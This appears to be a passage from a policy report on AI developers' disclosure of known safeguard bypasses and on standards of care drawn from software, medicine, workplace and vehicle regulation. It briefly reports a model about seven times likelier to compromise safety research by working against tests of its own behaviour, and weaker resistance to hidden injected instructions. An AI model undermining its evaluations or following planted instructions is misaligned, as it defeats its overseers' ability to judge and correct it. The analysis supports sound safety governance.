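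CAISS's sharpest criticism was that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 had a reassuring headline and gave little prominence to the ways the model had become less safe. CAISS called this the clearest case of the model "being presented better than the evidence shows". The card included a finding by the UK institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, for example by working against tests of its own behaviour. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm. CAISS found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

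A defender could reply that CAISS learned of the declines from Anthropic's own card. A ratio can also sound alarming but mean little without the starting rate, since a sevenfold rise from one case in 10,000 is much less serious than the same rise from one in 20. But most readers will remember the headline the company chose, and a few words in a 319-page document do little to inform anyone who has to decide whether to use the model.

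CAISS also objected that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, and had added a safeguard that makes the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling the user. In the launch post, Anthropic had promised to tell users whenever a classifier sent their request to Opus 4.8. The hidden safeguard doesn't contradict that promise, since it appears to work differently, but a customer who had read only the post would reasonably have expected to be told about both measures.

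Difficulty reproducing tests is a less severe problem for bypasses than for benchmarks. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its 1,000 hours of testing exactly, but anyone with an account who finds a universal bypass can refute a claim that none exists. It is much harder for outsiders to check a claim that a known bypass unlocks nothing important, because they would need the method, which the company has good reason to keep secret.

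### Whether blame produces silence

Defenders often warn that developers will stop admitting known bypasses if people use the admissions against them. This is plausible, because a plaintiff can use a system card in court and a regulator can base an order on it. Other industries offer some evidence.

Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment and bad publicity. Denmark then made reporting compulsory and confidential, and protected those who reported. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, says it received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The number of mistakes cannot have risen that much in a year, so fear must have suppressed most of the earlier reports.

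In medicine, lawyers long advised doctors not to admit errors. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about mistakes and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and that lawsuits fell by nearly two thirds. Claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. Still, the surge in lawsuits that opponents of disclosure had predicted did not happen. Because the hospitals also compensated patients, their experience is poor evidence for excusing a company merely because it was honest.

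Both examples differ from an AI release because the developer chooses to ship a model with a known bypass and earns money from it, while a controller who misjudges a distance gains nothing from the mistake. Danish controllers also report to people who can change procedures, whereas a developer can publish a system card without changing anything.

In October 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with four technology companies over how they had described intrusions connected with the SolarWinds hack. Unisys paid $4 million for telling investors that hacking was a hypothetical risk when it knew of two actual intrusions. Under a similar rule for AI, the warning that "no safeguard is perfect" would be inadequate if the developer knew of a working bypass.

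Anthropic's experience in June only partly tests the defenders' warning. The government withdrew Fable 5 after a report from Amazon, so it did not clearly punish Anthropic for anything in the system card. One company with legal duties to publish cannot show how others would behave, but after the harshest penalty any developer has suffered, Anthropic still disclosed the eleven-month classifier gap in August and further exploits by Trajectory Labs in September.

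Critics reply that if disclosure has no consequences, developers can release anything as long as they describe it first. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, argues that filling in a model card gives developers a natural moment to reconsider their safeguards, but that the disclosure is effective only if release depends on having those safeguards. The paper adds that a card which helps honest users find well-protected models also helps offenders find vulnerable ones. A company that publishes a weakness and does nothing about it may therefore leave the public worse off.

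In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed actions by Anthropic that seemed to contradict its commitment to safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its extensive reports and system cards. One of Calvin's items was a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed incidents of hacking by Claude on a "misconfiguration" and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Criticism seems to have made the company's account more accurate.

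A simple calculation shows what each side is overlooking. Suppose that disclosing a bypass costs a developer *D* in delay, bad publicity and lawsuits. Concealing it costs *H* if the truth comes out, which happens with probability *q*. A developer that considers only its own interests will disclose if

*D* < *qH*

If disclosure costs a developer $30 million and one in five hidden bypasses is discovered, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $150 million to make disclosure the cheaper choice. If outside testing raises the chance of discovery to three in five, the threshold falls to $50 million. Defenders concentrate on reducing the cost of disclosure, *D*, but a rule that reduced it to zero would also remove the pressure to fix the bypass. Critics who want every admission to be expensive raise *D* and often forget that the expected penalty for concealment has to rise with it.

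The better course is to judge a developer's report of a bypass separately from its decision to release the model. A regulator could promise never to increase a penalty because of an honest and prompt report, while punishing concealment heavily and still requiring repair or restricted access when the reported bypass is serious. Developers would then be no worse off for reporting a bypass honestly, but would remain accountable for selling the model without fixing it.

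### What a disclosure has to contain

Most of the paired readings above would narrow if developers answered the same six questions about each significant bypass.

| Question | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Which bypass? | Whether it knows of a specific method, partial progress or only a general weakness, and how broad the method is |
| How did someone find it? | The testers' skill, time and access, and whether they had finished |
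| What does it unlock? | The most harmful task completed, how often it worked, and what other tools could do |
| Who checked? | Who reproduced the bypass, who retested the repair, and what the company could redact |
| What is the developer doing? | The repair or other safeguard, when it took effect, and what remains open |
| What would trigger withdrawal? | The finding that would make the company restrict or remove the model, and how quickly |

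*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes something similar for research papers. It distinguishes types of safety claim, such as that a safeguard is adequate or that the remaining risk is acceptable, and lists the evidence a reader would need to evaluate each. The distinction is useful because developers often support one claim with evidence for another. A long search that found no universal bypass is evidence about the safeguards, but to judge the remaining risk, a reader also needs to know what a bypass would unlock and how quickly the developer could respond.

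Attackers will read these answers too, so the openness that allows accountability can also help people who would exploit the information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this the transparency-security trade-off. Developers can answer all six questions without publishing a prompt or naming the technique. If even a general answer would help an attacker, the developer can give it to an outside reviewer and publish a note of what it withheld, much as METR did with Anthropic's redactions.

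Anthropic's account of the Firefox exploit meets part of this standard. The company disclosed who found it, roughly how long the work took and what the model did. It did not report a repair, a retest or any result that would have led it to postpone the launch. The last omission is common, since neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's promise of rapid mitigation publicly specifies in advance when a model will be withdrawn.

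A fuller disclosure could be short. A hypothetical developer might write that two outside experts with ordinary access took 60 hours to find a method that completed four of ten realistic intrusion tasks, compared with one of ten using the best rival model. The developer's fix blocked that method, but the same experts found a new one after another 90 hours, and it still works. The developer might add that it sends the affected requests to an older model, and that it will suspend public access within six hours if anyone completes more than five of the ten tasks through the public service.

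A critic could object that four tasks are too many, or that six hours is too long to leave hospitals exposed. A defender could answer that few criminals have 90 hours of expert time, and that the older model blocks the most dangerous use. Even if they never agree, each could name a new test result that would change their mind.

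## Which standard of care fits: rules for AI and lessons from other industries

People who agree on every fact about a bypass may still disagree about whether the developer should have released the model, because they expect different levels of caution. Legislators have already faced this problem with software, medicines, industrial plants and cars, which all have weaknesses their makers know about, and the law sets different rules for each. The first rules for frontier AI mostly require developers to describe how they manage risk, and let them decide how much risk may remain.

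### Software: a bar at sale and repairs afterwards

Software companies have long sold products with known flaws and repaired them later. Shortly before Microsoft released Windows 2000, an internal memo reported more than 63,000 potential defects in it, though many were programmers' notes and not confirmed faults. Since 2003 the company has issued security patches on a fixed day each month. Most customers accept this because they would otherwise have to wait for an operating system with no flaws.

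The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will apply to "products with digital elements", which means most hardware and software that companies sell in Europe. Its central requirement, as given in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements (Annex I in regulation 2024/2847)* (2025), is that these products must come to market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". No other major law comes as close to banning the release of a model with a known bypass.

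The requirement applies only "where applicable" and on the basis of the maker's own risk assessment. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions, so a company may sell a product with a flaw that can be exploited only in a laboratory.

After the sale, the maker has to fix vulnerabilities without delay and test the product's security regularly, but it does not have to withdraw the product whenever someone finds a flaw. If it learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. According to the European Commission, the reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and the rest of the Act, including the bar on known vulnerabilities, will apply from 11 December 2027. Breaking the main requirements can then cost a company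 €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the reporting duty also covers older products, even ones the maker no longer supports, but only for exploited flaws the maker knows about. The company does not have to search its old products for flaws.

A similar rule for AI would have treated the two main findings about Fable 5 differently. Anthropic knew before launch that Trajectory Labs had obtained a Firefox exploit, so it would have had to close that route or show that attackers could not practically use it. Amazon reported its technique after launch, so Anthropic would have had to fix the weakness quickly but could have kept the model on sale. This division suits hosted models because delaying a launch usually disrupts fewer people than withdrawing a product people already depend on. The duty to test also makes it harder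 for a company to comply by not looking for weaknesses.

However, repairs to safeguards don't last as long as software patches, so having no known flaws at launch is weaker evidence that a model is secure than that a router is. The Act also mainly covers attacks on the product, but a bypass lets a user use the product to harm someone else. European regulators or courts may have to decide whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability.

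It is also unclear which hosted models the Act covers. Under its preamble, a remote service is covered if a product, such as a phone app, needs it to work and the same manufacturer is responsible for both. The Act could therefore cover a model that runs the developer's own chat app, but might not cover the same model when businesses use it only as a cloud service. A separate EU directive governs cloud companies' cybersecurity, but it mainly protects their own networks and services.

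### Medicines: when nobody can remove the harm

Drug regulators routinely approve drugs that cannot be made harmless. Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies around 1960. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that only registered doctors and pharmacies supplied it and that patients who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests. Drug makers must also report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days.

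Several of these terms would work for a model. The maker has to convince an outside body before sale that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it keeps collecting evidence afterwards. The restrictions on thalidomide resemble trusted access to a model.

A clinical trial can estimate how often a drug's side effects occur because nobody is trying to cause them. People do try to bypass a model's safeguards, and a bypass that no tester found in 1,000 hours may become common the day after someone publishes it. Patients also benefit from the drugs they take and can discuss the risks with a doctor, while the victim of a bypass has often never used the model.

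Opioid painkillers are a closer comparison, because people misuse them deliberately and the misuse also harms others. In 2012 the drug company Endo introduced a version of its painkiller Opana ER designed to be hard to crush and therefore hard to snort or inject. The FDA did not let Endo market it as abuse-deterrent, because the data did not show that the design would meaningfully reduce abuse. Users found ways to inject the new pills, and health officials linked this to an outbreak of HIV in Indiana. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug, and the company agreed the following month. The agency had never before tried to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of abuse.

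The FDA acted on what happened after people got past the safeguard. It did not require a tamper-proof pill, and it left other opioids with imperfect protection on the market. The same test is sensible for bypasses of AI safeguards, but the FDA's evidence took five years to accumulate. A regulator could not wait that long for evidence of harm from a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, so it would have to rely on tests of what the model can do once its safeguards are bypassed.

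### Workplaces: as low as reasonably practicable

British law has a standard for dangers that a business can reduce but not eliminate. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable" and owe a similar duty to anyone else their work puts at risk. Safety engineers call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

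The courts had already explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an underground road collapsed. An employer has to take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In the notation of the Hand formula, where *B* is the cost of a precaution and *PL* the expected harm it prevents, the employer may omit it only if

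*B* > *gPL*

The factor *g* is greater than one, so the law deliberately favours safety. Hand's negligence test is the same comparison with *g* equal to one. British law sets no fixed value for *g*. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, regulators suggested values of up to three for risks to workers and between two and ten for risks to the public, with higher values for greater risks.

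The factor can change whether the developer may release the model. In the earlier negligence example with a narrow bypass, waiting to close it completely would have cost another $24 million and prevented another $5 million of expected harm. Under Hand's formula, the developer could release the model. It could also do so with a factor of three, because $24 million is more than three times the expected harm, or $15 million. With a factor of ten, the developer would have to wait, because $24 million is less than $50 million.

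ALARP also sets a ceiling on risk. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, suggests that a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is intolerable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them for society's benefit. Above that level, a company cannot normally justify an activity by showing that further precautions would be too expensive. If the regulator prosecutes, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Placing a similar burden of proof on AI developers would help people harmed by a model whose safeguards were bypassed.

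This standard suits a model better than a list of forbidden flaws. It protects strangers, and it does not depend on finding every weakness, because the developer only has to consider whether another precaution is worth taking. Its main limitation is that new models lack the decades of records that often let engineers estimate how a pipe or valve will fail. Another is that the British duty concerns health and safety, so an AI version would need wider wording to cover a bank's financial losses.

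### Vehicles: recall for unreasonable risk

US car makers may sell vehicles that could be safer, but not ones with a known defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. A manufacturer that finds such a defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify owners and offer a free remedy. Dealers may not deliver a new car under recall until they have repaired it.

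A dispute over Hyundai and Kia cars shows how this works when a criminal causes the harm. Many of the two companies' American models had no immobiliser, a device that prevents the engine from starting without the right key. Immobilisers were standard on 26 percent of their 2015 models, compared with 96 percent of other makers'. After a method for stealing the cars spread on social media, thefts rose sharply, and by February 2023 NHTSA knew of at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

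In April 2023, 18 attorneys general asked the agency to order a recall. It declined in June because it had found no safety defect and attributed the danger to criminals who broke into the cars and drove them unsafely. No federal rule required immobilisers. Hyundai and Kia offered owners free anti-theft software instead of a recall.

If AI regulators adopted NHTSA's reasoning, a bypass could almost never justify a recall, since the harm usually comes from someone who misuses the model. That would make little sense for safeguards meant to stop misuse. The comparison with other car makers is more useful because nearly every competitor had shown that immobilisers were practical, even though leaving them out broke no federal rule.

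A recall can work better for a hosted model than for a car. Many owners never take their recalled cars in for repair, while an AI developer can update a hosted model for every customer at once. Developers can't do this for copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### The duty that California and New York left out

California almost adopted a general duty of care for AI developers. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which developers considered too close to a guarantee.

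Under the bill, courts judging a developer's care would have considered, among other factors, how its safety protocol compared with those of companies with comparably powerful models. A developer that knew of a universal bypass and had done less than its rivals to close it would have had a weak defense. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it concentrated on the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

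A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as less strict than the vetoed bill. In the findings that introduce the law, the legislature says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)*, 2025). But the operative sections do not require due care or specify how much risk may remain.

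New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law no longer contains the prohibition and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), closely tracks California's in many respects.

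Courts have applied words like "unreasonable" to cars and factories for decades, though Hochul's objection has some merit because a company cannot easily plan around such a word. Both states replaced the general duty with paperwork requirements instead of a more precise limit. Americans harmed by a bypass still have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place.

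### What the current rules require

The table compares the main rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Limit on remaining risk | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None, but a large developer must follow its own framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
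| New York RAISE Act | None, but a large developer must follow its own framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | The developer must find the risk acceptable under criteria it has set | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Voluntary, but the Commission has been able to fine developers under the Act since 2 August 2026 |
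| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | None | None | None | In force, with voluntary testing |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Because the threshold is based on computation rather than ability, the law might not cover a dangerous model that was trained more efficiently. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the definition of a covered model every year.

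A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and decides whether those safeguards are adequate for release. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, which it can do in a system card. The law therefore gives legal force to companies' own frameworks but sets no minimum for what companies must commit to in them. A developer that knew of a serious bypass could still release the model if its framework allowed this and the developer did not mislead the public about the risk.

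Most bypasses would not lead to an incident report, because a developer generally has to report only after somebody has suffered harm, or if the model has deceived the developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control. Anthropic would not have had to report Amazon's finding as a critical safety incident, because nobody had been hurt.

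Legislators weakened the bill before it passed, according to a California State Assembly document. They narrowed the definitions of some incidents to require actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The exemption could protect a company that honestly reported finding no universal bypass, but not a company whose staff had a working one when it made that report.

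SB 53 has one advantage over Anthropic's severity scale. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot use the exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer. This partly prevents each new release from adding to what counts as already available, although the developer could still argue that its model did not materially contribute to the harm.

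Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, is more favourable, arguing that companies have much of the expertise needed to manage the risks and that the evidence they disclose can support better rules later. But it too says California needs stronger independent assessment and enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

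New York may be able to develop its rules further. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make and enforce them. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, a new office in the department will administer the act, and the state's Attorney General will enforce parts of it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share three elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

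The Safety and Security chapter of the EU code goes further on remaining risk. A developer that signs it agrees to set criteria for acceptable risk and to release a model only if the risk meets those criteria, after allowing for uncertainty. Its safeguards must be robust enough against attempts to bypass them, and in most cases it must let independent evaluators test the model. The code also covers large cyberattacks that people direct, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the full code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

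The code sets no limit on the number of bypasses, and the developer still writes the criteria. But the Commission's AI Office can challenge those criteria, and under the AI Act the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Of the rules in the table, the code comes closest to a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonable, and the Act has the only penalties likely to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

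The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June, focuses on testing before release. It requires agencies to create a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities, and it lets the director of the NSA decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not specify what should happen if officials find a bypass during that time. It also creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but not for safeguard bypasses.

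The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5. This does not formally contradict the order, because the department relied on export law and the limit applies only to that section. But a developer reading the order on 9 June could reasonably have concluded that it would not have to apply for the government's permission.

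### Federal pre-emption

Congress could replace the state laws with a national standard, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

In December 2025 President Trump also signed an order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each of these moves, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported its position on 29 November. EPIC is right that a president cannot repeal a state law by order, although a court may strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

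Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On 23 July Obernolte proposed the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk.

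Mandatory audits would improve on California's law. But these duties, like those in state laws, govern how developers study and report risk and don't limit how much risk may remain at release. If Congress also blocked negligence claims, Americans would lose the main body of law that courts now use to judge whether a release was reasonable.

California is using litigation as well as SB 53. In November the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. The case concerns models in development, not the release of one with a known bypass. But if it succeeds, developers will find it harder to argue that disclosing a danger is enough.

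### One release under three standards

The laws and comparisons above suggest three possible standards for AI. A "no known bypass" standard would resemble the Cyber Resilience Act's rule for products at the time of sale, and a "reasonable reduction" standard would resemble the British duty. A "best current practice" standard would require a developer to do at least as much as the most careful companies in its industry, as most car makers did with immobilisers.

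A developer is ready to launch a powerful model, and each day of delay costs $1.5 million in lost profit and lost benefit to users. Outside testers have found a narrow bypass that makes the model write attacks on one brand of office router. A complete fix will take four days. If the developer launches now, the expected harm from attacks before the fix is ready is $1 million. Sending all questions about routers to an older model for those four days would cost $100,000 and prevent $900,000 of that harm.

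A government team has also made progress on a universal bypass. Its method already gets answers to single questions about many kinds of attack, and the team needs two more weeks to find out whether it works through long tasks. The developer estimates a 30 percent chance that it will. If it does, there is a 20 percent chance that criminals will discover the same method and do $400 million of harm before the developer notices. The expected harm is therefore $24 million (0.3 × 0.2 × $400 million). The developer has two ways to reduce it:

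- It can wait two weeks for the team to finish and then close the method. This costs $21 million and prevents $18 million of expected harm.
- It can launch to vetted customers only for those two weeks. This costs $9 million and prevents $15 million.

Under the no-known-bypass standard, the developer has to delay the launch by four days because of the router problem. The delay costs $6 million and prevents at most $1 million of harm. Nobody has a working universal bypass yet, so the developer may then release the model to everyone, even though such a bypass is the larger danger and the government team still has ten days of work left. Supporters could extend the standard to suspected bypasses, but skilled testers nearly always have a promising idea they have not finished trying, so the developer might never be allowed to launch.

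Reasonable reduction requires the developer to send the router questions to the older model. It does not require the four-day delay, which would cost another $5.9 million and prevent only another $100,000 of harm. For the suspected universal bypass, it requires the developer at least to limit the launch to vetted customers, since doing so costs less than the harm it prevents. Keeping the model from those customers too would cost another $12 million, four times the $3 million of further harm it would prevent. A regulator would allow the vetted launch if it used a disproportion factor of three, but would make the developer wait if it used ten.

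Best current practice also requires the developer to redirect the router questions, because Anthropic already does this with requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. It is less clear whether best practice requires the developer to let the team finish its test before launch, because OpenAI had GPT-5.6 retested after repairs, while Anthropic launched Fable 5 in the middle of a test. The developer has to wait if the standard is the strongest practice at any leading company, but it can probably launch before the test is finished if the standard is what most of them do.

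Now suppose that the developer waits and the team completes the universal bypass. The expected harm from launching without a repair rises to $80 million, and a repair takes a week and costs $10.5 million. All three standards now require the developer to fix the bypass before releasing the model to the public. After the repair, the standards lead to different results again if the team expects to find another universal bypass within days, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.6.

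| Situation | No known bypass | Reasonable reduction | Best current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bypass still open | Hold for four days | Release, with affected requests redirected | Release, with affected requests redirected |
| Universal bypass suspected, test unfinished | Release | Vetted customers only, or hold if the factor is ten | Hold if the strictest company sets the standard |
| Universal bypass confirmed | Hold | Hold | Hold |
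| Universal bypass closed, another expected soon | Release | Release only if the remaining risk is tolerable and no worthwhile precaution is left | Release after a retest |

The last row gives the strongest argument for reasonable reduction. Only that standard makes the developer consider bypasses that haven't been found yet as well as those that have. If the model could help someone kill thousands of people, the remaining risk might exceed the tolerable limit. The developer would then have to withhold the model, even if it knew of no unfixed bypass and had done everything its competitors do.

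The drawback is that the verdict depends on estimates, and the developer makes most of them. If the developer estimated the chance of a universal bypass at 10 percent instead of 30, the vetted launch would prevent only $5 million of harm at a cost of $9 million, and the plain comparison would allow a full public release. A company that wanted to launch would have a reason to prefer the lower figure.

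The other two standards can limit this problem. A regulator could use best current practice as a minimum, so that a developer could not cite an estimate to justify skipping a precaution that its leading competitors already take. It could also forbid release while anyone is known to have a working universal bypass that could lead to severe harm, because disagreement about probabilities is least likely to change the decision in that case. Reasonable reduction would apply to everything else, and outside testers would supply the most important estimates.

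Best practice should not be the only standard, because a whole industry can be careless. It also needs to take account of a company's circumstances. A small developer could not afford an automated search for bypasses as large as OpenAI's, and should not have to run one if its model is much weaker. But if its model is just as dangerous, lack of money is a reason to release it only to vetted customers or not at all, because the risk to people is the same whatever the developer can afford.

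The penalties also have to be large enough to affect the decision. In this example, SB 53's maximum fine for a violation is less than the cost of one day's delay, so a developer that thought only about money would pay the fine rather than wait the four days to fix the router problem.

### A higher bar for developers that promise safety

Anthropic and OpenAI both present themselves as unusually concerned with safety, and critics often judge them more harshly for that reason. One argument for holding such companies to a higher standard is that they benefit from this reputation. A hospital may choose a developer's model because the company says it is careful, and officials may supervise the company less closely for the same reason. A company that gains customers and influence this way should have to be as careful as it said it was.

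SB 53 already encourages developers to write vague safety frameworks. Suppose one developer's framework promises to suspend a model within six hours of confirming a dangerous universal bypass, and another's promises only a "timely" response. If both take ten hours, the first has broken its own framework and may owe up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied, even though both exposed people to the same danger for the same time.

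Holding the companies that promise the most to a higher standard could make the public less safe. Attackers will target a model regardless of how its developer advertises it. If the law expected more of Anthropic than of a rival with an equally dangerous model, the rival could save money by promising nothing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but it was right to say in June that rules for bypasses should be "applied equally across frontier model developers".

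A company's knowledge is a better reason to expect more of it. American negligence law already takes special knowledge into account, so an experienced surgeon cannot excuse a mistake by saying that an ordinary doctor would have made it. A developer whose researchers understand that a narrow bypass could become a universal one should act on that understanding, even if a less expert company would have missed the danger. This standard need not reward ignorance, as long as every developer of a comparably dangerous model must do a minimum amount of testing.

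Promises should count differently. They can make a company liable for deception, or for breaking a specific commitment that customers or officials relied on. For example, Anthropic broke its word if Fable 5's safeguards did not meet the condition it set in April for a wider release. Whether the release was also careless depends on the danger, the available precautions and what the company knew, and the answer would be the same for a developer that had never mentioned safety.
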